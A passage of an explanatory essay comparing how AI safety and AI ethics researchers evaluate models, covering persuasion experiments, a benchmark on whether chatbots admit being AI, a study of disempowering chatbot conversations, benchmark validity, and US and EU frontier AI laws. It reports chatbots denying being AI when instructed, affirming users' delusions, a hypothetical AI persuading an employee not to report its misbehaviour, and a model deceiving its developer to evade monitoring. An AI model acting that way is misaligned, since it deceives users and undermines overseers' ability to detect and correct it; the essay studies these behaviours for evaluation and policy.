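Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, during which they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write messages as short and as slow as the debaters'. Without these limits, it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under them. The models' advantage over the debaters therefore depended on the conditions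 of the conversation, which supports the ethics researchers' view that evaluators have to study the setting along with the model.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to make the persuaders as effective as possible, then measured their average effect on listeners. They told the models to use the strategy that had worked best in earlier research, and for the donations they used the model that had persuaded best so far. They gave the debaters paid research time, a choice of issues and a chance to win £1,000. The listeners were paid volunteers from an online panel. The main result is therefore the average effect of a nearly optimal persuader on people who had agreed to a long chat. Most people who get an unwanted political message will leave much sooner.

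An average over listeners hides differences between them, just as an average over benefits claimants does. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 49 subgroups and found that the AI had a significant lead in 45. The lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4). An ethics researcher might start by examining that gap. A safety researcher might worry more about a single listener, such as an employee whom an AI system tries to talk out of reporting its misbehavior, but this experiment provides little evidence about such a case.

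The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. How reassuring this is depends on the threat model, because a fraudster needs his victim to stay persuaded only until the money arrives, while a campaign needs voters to stay persuaded until polling day.

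None of these outcomes is a harm in itself. People change their minds for good reasons, and a donation to Save the Children is usually good. To measure harm, the researchers would have to define it, for example as persuasion that relies on false claims. They checked the claims and found that inaccurate ones were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation also had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had made things up. This complicates the case for letting affected people judge an AI system's output, because they can't always tell when they have been manipulated, even though they may be the right people to say what counts as manipulation.

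### Asking a chatbot whether it is human

AISI took a different approach in *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI systems admit to being AI. Its researchers studied people first, then used what they learned to test models. They asked 503 people in the UK about times they had been unsure whether they were dealing with a human, and most of the examples came from customer service. Because a survey of that size would catch few scams, the researchers also searched Reddit for discussions of scams and fake dating profiles.

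They then gave 784 people from 49 countries hypothetical conversations based on these reports, and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. The participants typed or spoke 3,152 replies in five languages. Only 31% asked directly, with a question such as "Are you a bot?" Others asked whether the speaker was married, or suggested a video call. People in the dating scenarios asked directly less often, probably because a real match might take offense. Questions an AI model wrote for the same purpose were much less varied.

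When the researchers put the direct questions to 17 text models, the share of answers that identified the model as AI ranged from 8% to 92%. For six speech models, it ranged from 10% to 57%. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did. A developer that tested its chatbot with a few questions of its own could therefore have got almost any result. AISI concludes that safety evaluations have to be "grounded in how people actually behave", a conclusion that an ethics paper could also have reached.

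*RealityTest* also includes a search for the worst case. When the researchers added one sentence to the best performers' instructions telling them never to say that they were AI, these models admitted it only 3% to 27% of the time. A benefits office can use the typical-use results to see what might happen if it gives the chatbot a role and says nothing about disclosure. The stress test shows what a scammer could get from the same models with almost no effort. Both groups of evaluators can use the same questions and scoring, so on this topic they can study both the typical user and the most dangerous one.

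Combining the two was unusually easy here because a chatbot either says that it is an AI or it doesn't. Even so, the researchers decided what counted as admitting it, and scored evasive answers as failures. They left indirect questions out of the main results because they thought it was less clear how a model should respond to them. For example, if a lonely man asks a companion chatbot whether it is married, and it stays in character and says no, it is unclear whether it has deceived him. Most participants didn't ask directly, so a chatbot that scores well on direct questions might still mislead them. Participants supplied the wording for the test but didn't help decide what an honest answer would be. Because the conversations were hypothetical, the results can't show what people believed after an evasive answer, or what they did next.

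### What 1.5 million conversations show

Participants in experiments do what researchers ask of them, so evaluators who want to know what people do of their own accord can look at companies' records. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. By their definition, an AI system disempowers someone if it leads her to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that aren't really hers, or act against her own values.

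A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A conversation has severe potential to distort a user's view of reality if the chatbot confirms her delusion about a government plot, and to distort her actions if she hands over many decisions in several parts of her life.

People couldn't read so many conversations, and for privacy reasons Anthropic didn't want them to. A small model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of disempowerment, and on warning signs such as emotional attachment or a personal crisis. AI models also grouped similar conversations and summarized each group, so the researchers could see patterns without reading anyone's messages.

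Severe potential for distorting reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one in 300 involved a user who seemed severely vulnerable. The rates differed greatly by subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% for software development. Because software development made up about 40% of use, an overall rate would have understated the problem in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Sharma and colleagues also point out that even small rates can amount to many conversations. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000.

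These figures depend on the classifier's accuracy. When Sharma and colleagues compared its ratings with those of human reviewers, more than 95% were within one level. But there are only four levels, so a rating of "severe" where a human chose "moderate" would still be within one level. Because severe cases are rare, even small errors matter. If the classifier wrongly rated 0.05% of ordinary conversations as severe, it would produce about 750 false alarms in 1.5 million conversations, while the reported rate corresponds to only 1,140 cases. Sharma and colleagues say that their method doesn't give high-precision estimates.

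The study's subject brings the two communities closer. Sharma and colleagues connect it to gradual disempowerment, a safety scenario in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over their roles in the economy and culture. They look for an early and much milder form of this in the kind of everyday use that ethics researchers want to study, such as messages to boyfriends and arguments with neighbors.

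It does much less for someone looking for the most dangerous user, because the first model also discarded conversations with malicious users. The researchers reasonably didn't want to count a refusal to help a criminal as disempowering him. A company could search the same records for attackers, but it would need a different filter and a different definition of harm. It would also find only attackers who had used its own chatbot, not those running a stolen or openly available model on their own computers.

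The records also don't settle who should define disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for it. Some of those users might say they wanted a ready-made message and got a good one. The researchers could reply that people often enjoy flattery that does them no good, and they did find a few users who regretted sending what the chatbot had written. Neither a rating at the end of a chat nor a researcher's checklist shows what those users would think a year later. To learn that, someone would have to ask them then, with their consent, and let them dispute the categories.

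Many of the people a chatbot affects never use it and hardly appear in its records. In the conversations with potential for distorting reality, the most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling. The chatbot told users that their partners were narcissists or abusers, and sometimes told users to leave them. Some of those partners were no doubt abusive, but the records contain only the user's account of them. A man whose wife leaves him after such a conversation can't give it a bad rating, and he can't ask the company to correct what its chatbot said about him because he probably doesn't know the conversation took place.

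The records also leave out most of the organizations that build on a company's models. If the benefits office ran its chatbot on Claude through an API, its claimants' conversations wouldn't be among the 1.5 million from Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts so that other companies can repeat the analysis, and the office could run them on its own transcripts. But the office still wouldn't hear from claimants who gave up before typing anything, or from a husband whose wife described him as separated. Evaluators would have to find those people through complaints, advice centers or interviews, which takes more time than running a classifier and requires deciding in advance whom to look for.

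## Do the two sides mean the same thing by a rigorous evaluation?

People in AI safety and AI ethics say very similar things about how to measure well. They want evaluators to define what a test measures, report how uncertain the result is, and show that the score predicts something outside the test. They also distrust leaderboards, the public tables that rank models by benchmark score. Even people who build safety benchmarks have these doubts. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which describes an industry consortium's benchmark, acknowledges that benchmarks can mislead and can push researchers toward narrow goals. It adds that critics fault some benchmarks for using test items that don't resemble real-world data.

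But two evaluators can meet all these demands and still report very different numbers. Suppose the safety evaluator and the ethics evaluator both test whether the benefits office's chatbot reveals another claimant's address. They agree on what counts as revealing an address, write 1,000 questions of the kind people ask about a relative's claim, and ask the chatbot each one ten times. It reveals an address in 10% of the 10,000 answers.

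The ethics evaluator reports 10%, because most people with such a question ask it once. The safety evaluator is thinking of a violent man looking for the wife who left him, and such a man would keep asking. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10), so she reports 65%. The margin of error is about 0.6 points for the 10% figure and about 3 points for the 65% figure. Both figures are statistically sound, but neither reflects how much more a leaked address endangers a woman in hiding than it does most claimants.

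### What an evaluation science would involve

Weidinger and colleagues proposed a program to address the common complaints in their 2025 paper on an "evaluation science". The group included people from Google DeepMind, Microsoft Research, Hugging Face, Anthropic and three universities. They argue that a science needs theories that researchers can test, instruments that give consistent results, and findings that hold outside the experiment. They call for AI evaluation metrics that apply to real-world performance, regular revision of those metrics, and institutions that can pay for serious testing.

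Their history of car safety shows what revising a metric can involve. The car industry first blamed drivers for accidents, which led to driver education, licenses and laws against drunk driving. When accidents kept rising, attention moved to seatbelts and the design of the car, and engineers began to measure "crashworthiness". In Europe this idea later grew to cover pedestrians and cyclists. Engineers could not have learned anything about cyclists from even perfect measurements of the force on a driver's chest, so someone first had to decide that people outside the car counted.

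Institutions matter partly because testing has become expensive. Running Stanford's HELM, a large suite of benchmarks, once on 30 models in 2022 cost researchers $38,000 in fees, even though Anthropic and Microsoft let them use their models for free. Running the downloadable models took another 20,000 hours on A100s, a type of AI chip. An advice center checking a chatbot for its clients couldn't afford anything like this, so it would depend on whatever a richer organization had chosen to test.

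Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that "evaluations are not neutral", since nobody can test every use and any choice of what to test favors some problems over others. They suggest starting with the riskiest uses, such as medicine, law, education and finance, or with systems that affect the most vulnerable people. These rules can lead to different choices. Evaluators might start with a tool that helps investment bankers draft contracts under the first rule, and with the benefits chatbot under the second.

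A safety evaluator might reject both starting points because they begin with places where organizations use AI, which leaves out a criminal running a stolen model at home. She could accept everything Weidinger and colleagues say about theories and instruments and still spend her whole budget testing for hacking and biological weapons risks. The researchers don't say how to divide a budget between her tests and the benefits office's, or who should decide.

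### What 210 safety benchmarks test

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues checked how far 210 existing benchmarks meet such standards. They defined safety as preventing or reducing harm from AI, so they included tests for social bias as well as tests for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

They sorted the benchmarks with the Rumsfeld matrix, a risk-management grid that classifies risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them. Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test only for known risks with triggers chosen in advance. Another 33 search for new examples of a known type of risk. Five test for problems that machine learning researchers have documented but safety testers usually ignore, such as how a model behaves when its inputs differ from its training data. Only two look for failures that nobody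 had predicted.

The scoring is also crude. Pass-or-fail rates are the main or only result for 166 of the benchmarks (79%), so an insulting joke and instructions for a nerve agent could each count as one failure. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify their scale by citing earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. Nearly all of the 210 acknowledge some uncertainty, usually in a disclaimer. About two-thirds test a single question and answer, which would miss the man who keeps asking for his wife's address. One team member classified the benchmarks and another checked the results, and the team describes the counts as indicative.

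These criticisms apply equally to both communities. They apply to a bias test that inserts different ethnic groups into the same sentence as much as to a fixed list of jailbreaks. But the two communities would probably look for unknown risks in different places. A safety researcher might run hundreds of AI agents together to see whether they do anything strange. An ethics researcher might point out that a risk unknown to the people who build benchmarks can be very familiar to the people it affects. When the chatbot misread "go away for work", some claimants probably knew about the problem months before the office did.

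### From a refusal rate to a number of incidents

Yu and colleagues also show how to make a common safety score more informative. Many benchmarks report a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model turns down. That rate treats every kind of request as equally common. To correct for this, they multiply the share of requests that the model doesn't refuse by how often people make such requests:

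calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rates in their example come from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. The prevalences come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations. The model is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, so the numbers illustrate the method and don't describe current systems.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Estimated failures per million requests |
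|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

For sexual content, the estimated failure rate is (1 − 0.806) × 0.0593 = 0.0115, or 11,500 failures per million requests. For violence, it is (1 − 0.848) × 0.0079 = 0.0012, or 1,200 per million. The refusal rates are only about four percentage points apart, but the estimated number of failures differs almost tenfold.

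The inputs here are from the paper's appendix. In at least one version of the paper, the table in the main text swaps the refusal rates and the results for violence and sexual content, which makes violence look like the larger problem. Multiplying the inputs in that table gives about 0.0015 for violence and 0.009 for sexual content, which don't match its printed results.

The corrected number is better than a bare refusal rate, but anyone who uses it has to assume that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's requests, most of which an AI model wrote. They also have to assume that refusing is the right response. A model may be right to refuse someone who wants instructions for hurting himself but wrong to refuse a teenager who says she has started hurting herself.

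The correction also leaves out how bad each failure is. Suppose one request in ten million asks for help with making a pathogen, and the model answers half of them. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.0000001, or one failure in 20 million requests. Failures involving sexual content would be 230,000 times as common. If the safety evaluator thinks helping with a pathogen is more than 230,000 times as bad, she will still put the pathogen first, and counting conversations cannot show whether she is right.

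### Whose exposure counts?

Multiplying by exposure also requires deciding whose exposure to count, as another of Yu and colleagues' examples shows. They built a small benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. To estimate each model's "potential-harm burden", they multiplied the number of relevant interactions by how serious the situation was and by how far the response fell short of good care.

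In scenarios about suicide attempts that led to injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden from GPT-5.6 Sol was still about 14 times as large because far more teenagers use ChatGPT, with an estimated 46,200 interactions a month for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2,300 for Claude Sonnet 5. The burden per interaction was about 0.34 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 5, so by this measure the average interaction with GPT-5.6 Sol was less harmful. A health official deciding which company to call first would want the total burden, while a parent choosing a chatbot would want the burden per interaction.

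Yu and colleagues present these estimates as illustrations. They had to assume how often teenagers talk to chatbots about their mental health, and the AI judge that scored the responses agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of 30 checked items.

In a third example, they estimate what copyright violations by GPT-4 Turbo might cost a medium-sized platform in a year. They multiply 3.65 million requests a year by the share that look like jailbreaks (about 1%), a 0.6% failure rate, the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit (about 0.2%) and a typical award of $31,591. The product is about $13,800, which they round to $10,000 because they only want the order of magnitude.

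That figure measures the company's legal costs. An illustrator who can't afford a lawyer adds nothing to it, however much work she loses. The typical award is also the midpoint of the awards on a logarithmic scale, and a few enormous awards pull the ordinary average far above it. If the awards follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on that scale, the average is around $400,000, and the expected yearly cost is closer to $180,000. Yu and colleagues chose the typical award because they wanted a baseline, not a worst case. A safety evaluator would probably choose differently, because she worries about the rare, enormous losses.

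Some engineers doubt that anyone should calculate risk for AI systems this way. Yu and colleagues cite Roel Dobbe, a system safety researcher, who argues that estimating a component's chance of failure may miss failures that emerge from interactions. Yu and colleagues reply that nuclear power and aviation have the same difficulty, and that engineers there use rough probabilities to find the largest risks, then add safety margins and other kinds of analysis. This is a good defense of using the numbers to decide where to look first, but a weaker one if the benefits office wants to use one of them to declare its chatbot safe.

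### Different kinds of validity

Evaluators can mean several things by "valid". One is construct validity, which means that a test measures what its name claims. Both communities complain in much the same terms that tests lack it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, in their 2026 comparison of the two fields, quote an ethics paper's complaint that many benchmarks don't clearly define what they claim to measure. They also quote a safety paper on probes, tools that read a model's internal activity. The probes were meant to find out whether the model represents a statement as true, but they might instead have detected whether the sentence contained a word like "not".

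A reliable test gives similar results when repeated, even if it measures the wrong thing every time. External validity is whether the result holds outside the test, and here the communities start to differ because they have different people in mind. A hacking benchmark might predict very well how much the chatbot would help a criminal but not predict at all how it would treat claimants.

The two sides also worry about different errors. Safety evaluators mainly fear that weak elicitation will make a model look less capable than it is, and they can choose to err on the side of caution.

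An ethics evaluator often risks harming people whether his estimate is too low or too high. If he underestimates how often the chatbot misadvises people with limited English, they will keep getting bad advice. If he overestimates it, the office may block them from using the chatbot and send them to a telephone line with a two-hour wait. He needs an accurate figure for that group and needs to know what the office will do with it.

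That second need leads to what specialists in educational testing call consequential validity, which concerns what happens when people use a score. Suppose the evaluator correctly measures the chatbot's overall error rate as 2%, and the office closes its telephone line because of the result. Claimants with limited English, who get a wrong answer 21% of the time, now have nobody to call. An ethics researcher might say that the evaluation was invalid for this purpose. A safety researcher might reply that the measurement was fine and the office made a bad decision.

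Testing specialists have argued for decades about whether consequences are part of validity. If they are, an evaluator who has calculated the error rate still has to find out how the office plans to use it.

Safety evaluators think about consequences too. METR and AISI were both concerned that a score would reassure people when it shouldn't. METR worried that developers would write tests their own models could pass, and AISI declined to certify any system as safe. Ethics researchers share this concern, but they also ask whether measuring something changes which problems people argue about. Yu and colleagues think fairness metrics suited scholars, companies, advocates and journalists but confined the debate to narrow technical terms and missed basic questions of justice. They warn that safety benchmarks could have the same effect.

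### Safety scores that follow capability

Safety researchers have found serious problems with their own field's benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether "safety" scores measure anything other than how capable a model is. Several of the researchers, including the two leads, worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on benchmarks of ordinary abilities, such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They used a statistical technique called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they treated it as a single capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings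 agreed. A correlation of 100% would mean that the rankings were identical, and zero would mean that they were unrelated.

Two widely used tests of "alignment" with human preferences followed capability closely. Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, had a 62.1% correlation with capability. MT-Bench, in which an AI judge scores conversations on 80 questions, had a 78.7% correlation. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A company could therefore raise its alignment scores just by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

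These correlations describe the models of 2024, and they are imprecise because 26 models is a small sample. Even if the models were unrelated to one another, which they weren't, a correlation of 62% would have a 95% interval from roughly 30% to 80%. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low, so the Chatbot Arena result alone doesn't rule out a low correlation.

They recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability. This would help a funder who wants to pay for safety research that wouldn't happen anyway. It would be less useful to the benefits office, which should want a more capable chatbot if it gives claimants better advice, whether or not anyone calls the improvement safety.

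A high correlation also doesn't show that a test measures the wrong thing. A good test of dangerous hacking skill should correlate strongly with general capability, because models that program better are usually better at breaking into computers. Ren and colleagues score every benchmark so that higher means safer, so such a test would show a strong negative correlation, meaning that models become less safe as they become more capable. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A test that assigned scores at random would have a correlation of about zero.

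### How often do the two fields engage?

If both communities want better measurement, we might expect them to discuss it with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for such discussion in all 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES and in 1,780 safety papers.

They had an AI model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. The engagement scale measured how directly a paper addressed the other field's positions, and the integration scale measured how far it brought the two fields' concerns together. A paper counted as disengaged if it scored 1 or 2 on both scales. After excluding 19 papers whose full text wasn't available, 95.4% were disengaged.

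Of the other 163 papers, 72 presented both fields' concerns without discussing their differences. Another 59 discussed the differences and tried to combine the concerns, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call critical bridging. The remaining 32 attacked or rejected the other field's view, and 26 of these came from ethics. Some of the 26 argued that a focus on future catastrophe hides harm that AI already causes.

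Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring can't detect a refusal. A paper about errors in a robot's vision system would count as disengaged if it never brought up AI ethics. The 95.4% figure therefore doesn't mean that nearly everyone is hostile to the other field. It also doesn't mean that they have never heard of it, since about a quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers referred to the other field, mostly in passing. There is also no comparison with other neighboring fields, such as statistics and economics, so it is hard to say how unusual 95.4% is.

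To check the AI's scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves: the 172 that the AI had first placed outside the disengaged group and a random 100 from inside it. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the AI, they then read its reasons and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but it also made their scores less independent of the AI's.

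A sample of 100 is also too small to rule out missed papers. Even if all 100 were correctly classified as disengaged, the true error rate among all the papers classified that way could be as high as 3%. This would add about 100 papers to the 163 that engage and lower the disengaged share to around 92.5%. The main finding would still hold, but the number of papers that engage is much less certain.

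### A shared problem with different aims

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both fields worry about problems with benchmarks, including badly specified tests, unsuitable metrics and leaks of test questions into training data. But they found that ethics researchers want better evaluations mainly to promote fairness and equitable outcomes, while safety researchers want them to measure poor performance, misuse and capabilities that people can't control.

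They then had another AI model look for themes in the 163 papers. The most common was that claims about safety need better evidence, which appeared in 53 of the 71 ethics papers and 70 of the 92 safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think a joint account of what evaluations can establish may be the largest opportunity for the two fields to work together. But these papers were unusual in engaging with the other field or combining its concerns with their own, and nobody checked the AI's themes against an independent human reading.

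The 59 papers that bridge the fields also leave out much of the technical work. None proposed ways to make models more robust against attack, while about 20% of the disengaged papers did. The bridging papers concentrated on values and governance, such as whose preferences a model should learn, so a security tester who builds hacking tasks would find little in them about her methods.

Co-authorship provides other evidence. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. They also found that 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected through co-authors within five steps. When they kept the network the same but randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was 21.5%. The fields are therefore further apart than chance would explain, but this particular gap is modest.

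Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few well-connected people connect the two fields. The top 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the top 1% still lie on 52.9% of these paths. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having a great many co-authors, rather than from the division between safety and ethics.

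Co-authorship is an imperfect guide to whether people share ideas. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher could learn about construct validity from the same textbook without ever meeting, or write a paper together and still disagree about what to test.

Roytburg and Miller propose benchmarks that the two fields would share. A model might have to both resist jailbreaks and treat social groups equally. Such a test could reveal conflicts that separate tests miss. For example, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic language biased a model against marginalized groups. But a shared benchmark would still need a scoring rule. Suppose one model resists 95% of jailbreaks and has a six-point gap in accuracy between groups, while another resists 90% and has a one-point gap. Whoever sets the weights or pass marks will decide which model scores better, and measuring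 the four numbers more precisely won't help them choose.

Neither study can show whether the calls for rigor since 2024 have brought the fields closer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give one disengagement figure for all years combined. They say they collected papers up to July 9, 2025, although the examples they cite from their collection include some AIES papers from that October. Roytburg and Miller pool papers from 2020 to 2025, but their data lacks the 2025 papers from ICML and NeurIPS, two of the largest machine learning conferences. Neither study covers the large studies of people and real use that appeared in 2026.

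Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's appendix includes one measure over time, a year-by-year comparison of the two fields' titles and abstracts. The texts became more similar, mainly because safety papers moved closer to ethics papers. The researchers suggest that the fields may be converging, but warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound alike. Even a real convergence in vocabulary could mean only that more safety researchers now write about "validity" and "sociotechnical" risk. To find out whether their aims have changed too, someone would have to score papers from before and after 2024 in the same way and record what each evaluation was for.

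## Which harms do laws and company policies require anyone to measure?

A developer about to release a model has to know which tests the law requires, even if it hasn't settled the argument between AI safety and AI ethics. In the United States, the new state laws on the most advanced models deal with catastrophes, while rules on discrimination mostly apply to organizations that use AI to make decisions about people. The EU has rules of both kinds, but it has postponed the main ones on decisions about people.

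### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also happen in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the model evades the control of its developer or user; or the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft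 if a person did it.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed concerned "critical harm", which TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes as an event that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, or does $1 billion or more in property damage. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended law replaced this with California's "catastrophic risk". California had also changed its own figure, which a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives as more than 100 people.

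The definition counts deaths as well as money, so it could cover an attack that closed the clinics in a poor region, even if the damage cost little.

The three routes exclude more harms than the numbers do. Suppose benefits offices across the country used the same model, and it misread the questions of 300,000 claimants, who each had to repay $4,000, or $1.2 billion in total. Bad advice isn't one of the three routes, and a regulator would have trouble calling 300,000 separate mistakes a single incident.

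The definition might not cover the criminal who wants to get into the hospital's network. Its provision on expert help mentions only weapons, and its provision on cyberattacks requires that the model act without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who directs every step is, in a sense, overseeing the model, so a developer could argue that a model which makes human hackers much more dangerous poses no catastrophic risk in the legal sense. A court might decide that a criminal's supervision isn't "meaningful". The definition would fit much better if the criminal gave one instruction and left the model to do the rest.

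The laws also exclude harm from information that people could find in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. This gives developers a legal reason to test for uplift, since a model's correct answer about a pathogen matters less if the same answer is in a library book.

California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. This requirement doesn't extend to the definition of catastrophic risk.

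### Who runs the tests, and who checks them

Under all three laws, the developer does the testing. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses its models against them. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. California and New York require identical frameworks and reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

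None of the laws sets a test result at which a developer must hold a model back. New York's legislators first passed a version that would have prohibited a release that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such rule, but it does require a developer to follow its own framework. A court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and $3 million for each later one.

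This makes a company's promises enforceable, but also gives it a reason to promise less. If a developer promises in its framework to delay any model that scores above 60% on a hacking test, the state can penalize it for releasing one that scores 65%. If the developer promises only that managers will consider the score, it is hard to see what would count as a violation.

Requirements for independent checks are weaker still. California and New York require a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risk, but the law firm Latham & Watkins calls this a "self-described policy commitment". An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but the enacted law doesn't. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an annual independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90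 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* before its final passage bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making the fee depend on the result. It also lets the auditor read the documents without redactions. That would improve on METR's assessment of Anthropic, where the public could not see most of the key evidence.

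But the auditor's job is to report whether the developer has complied with the law and how well its internal controls work. A developer could choose a poor test, set the threshold too high, follow its own framework exactly and still pass. Someone would have to audit the test itself to find out whether it measures the danger and whether the testers tried hard enough to bring the danger out.

Developers also have to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts as one, even if nobody gets hurt, as long as the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Members of the public can report incidents too, but a claimant's loss of a year of benefits wouldn't qualify.

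The laws do require a little of what an ethics evaluator would want. Every frontier developer must list its model's supported languages and intended uses, but it doesn't have to report how well the model works in each language, which the benefits office needs to know.

### Rules about decisions

New York's RAISE Act is unusual among American state laws on AI. Most of the others focus on bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers, according to the employment law firm Fisher Phillips. These laws usually cover a particular decision, such as whom to hire, and apply to whoever makes it.

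New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is one of the most specific measurement requirements. An employer that relies on software to screen applicants must get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates the rate at which the software selects people in each group, then divides each rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. If the software advances 200 of 500 men (40%) and 90 of 300 women (30%), the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75.

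The law therefore specifies the metric, unlike the frontier laws, but it sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the software. The auditor compares groups by sex, race and ethnicity, so the audit can miss discrimination against disabled or older applicants. The auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In a pool of 800 applicants, the auditor could exclude a group of 15, even if the software had rejected all of them.

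California's regulations on automated decisions in employment, in force since October 2025, give employers an incentive to test for bias but don't require it. If a rejected applicant sues for discrimination, the court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. Ignoring a bad result could therefore be expensive. But the incentive depends on applicants who suspect that software rejected them and can afford to find out.

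The EU AI Act goes much further. It lists high-risk uses, including hiring, education, credit and public benefits. Companies that supply systems for these uses must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and test the systems before selling them. Before a public office first uses such a system, it must assess how the system could harm the rights of the people affected. For most uses on the list, the supplier checks its own compliance, much as a frontier developer does in California.

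Hardly anyone has to measure these harms yet. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI until December 2, 2027, for uses like hiring and benefits, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, the benefits chatbot might not be covered. The list covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim them. Software that decided the woman must repay her money would very likely be on it. A chatbot that only answers questions about the benefits rules probably wouldn't be, even though her trouble began with its answer.

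### The EU's compulsory risks

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers who don't sign are still legally required to follow the rules.

Every signatory to the code has to assess four risks: hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also has to consider whether its model could pose other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to public mental health. If a signatory concludes that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination, it doesn't have to give discrimination the full assessment that the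 four compulsory risks require.

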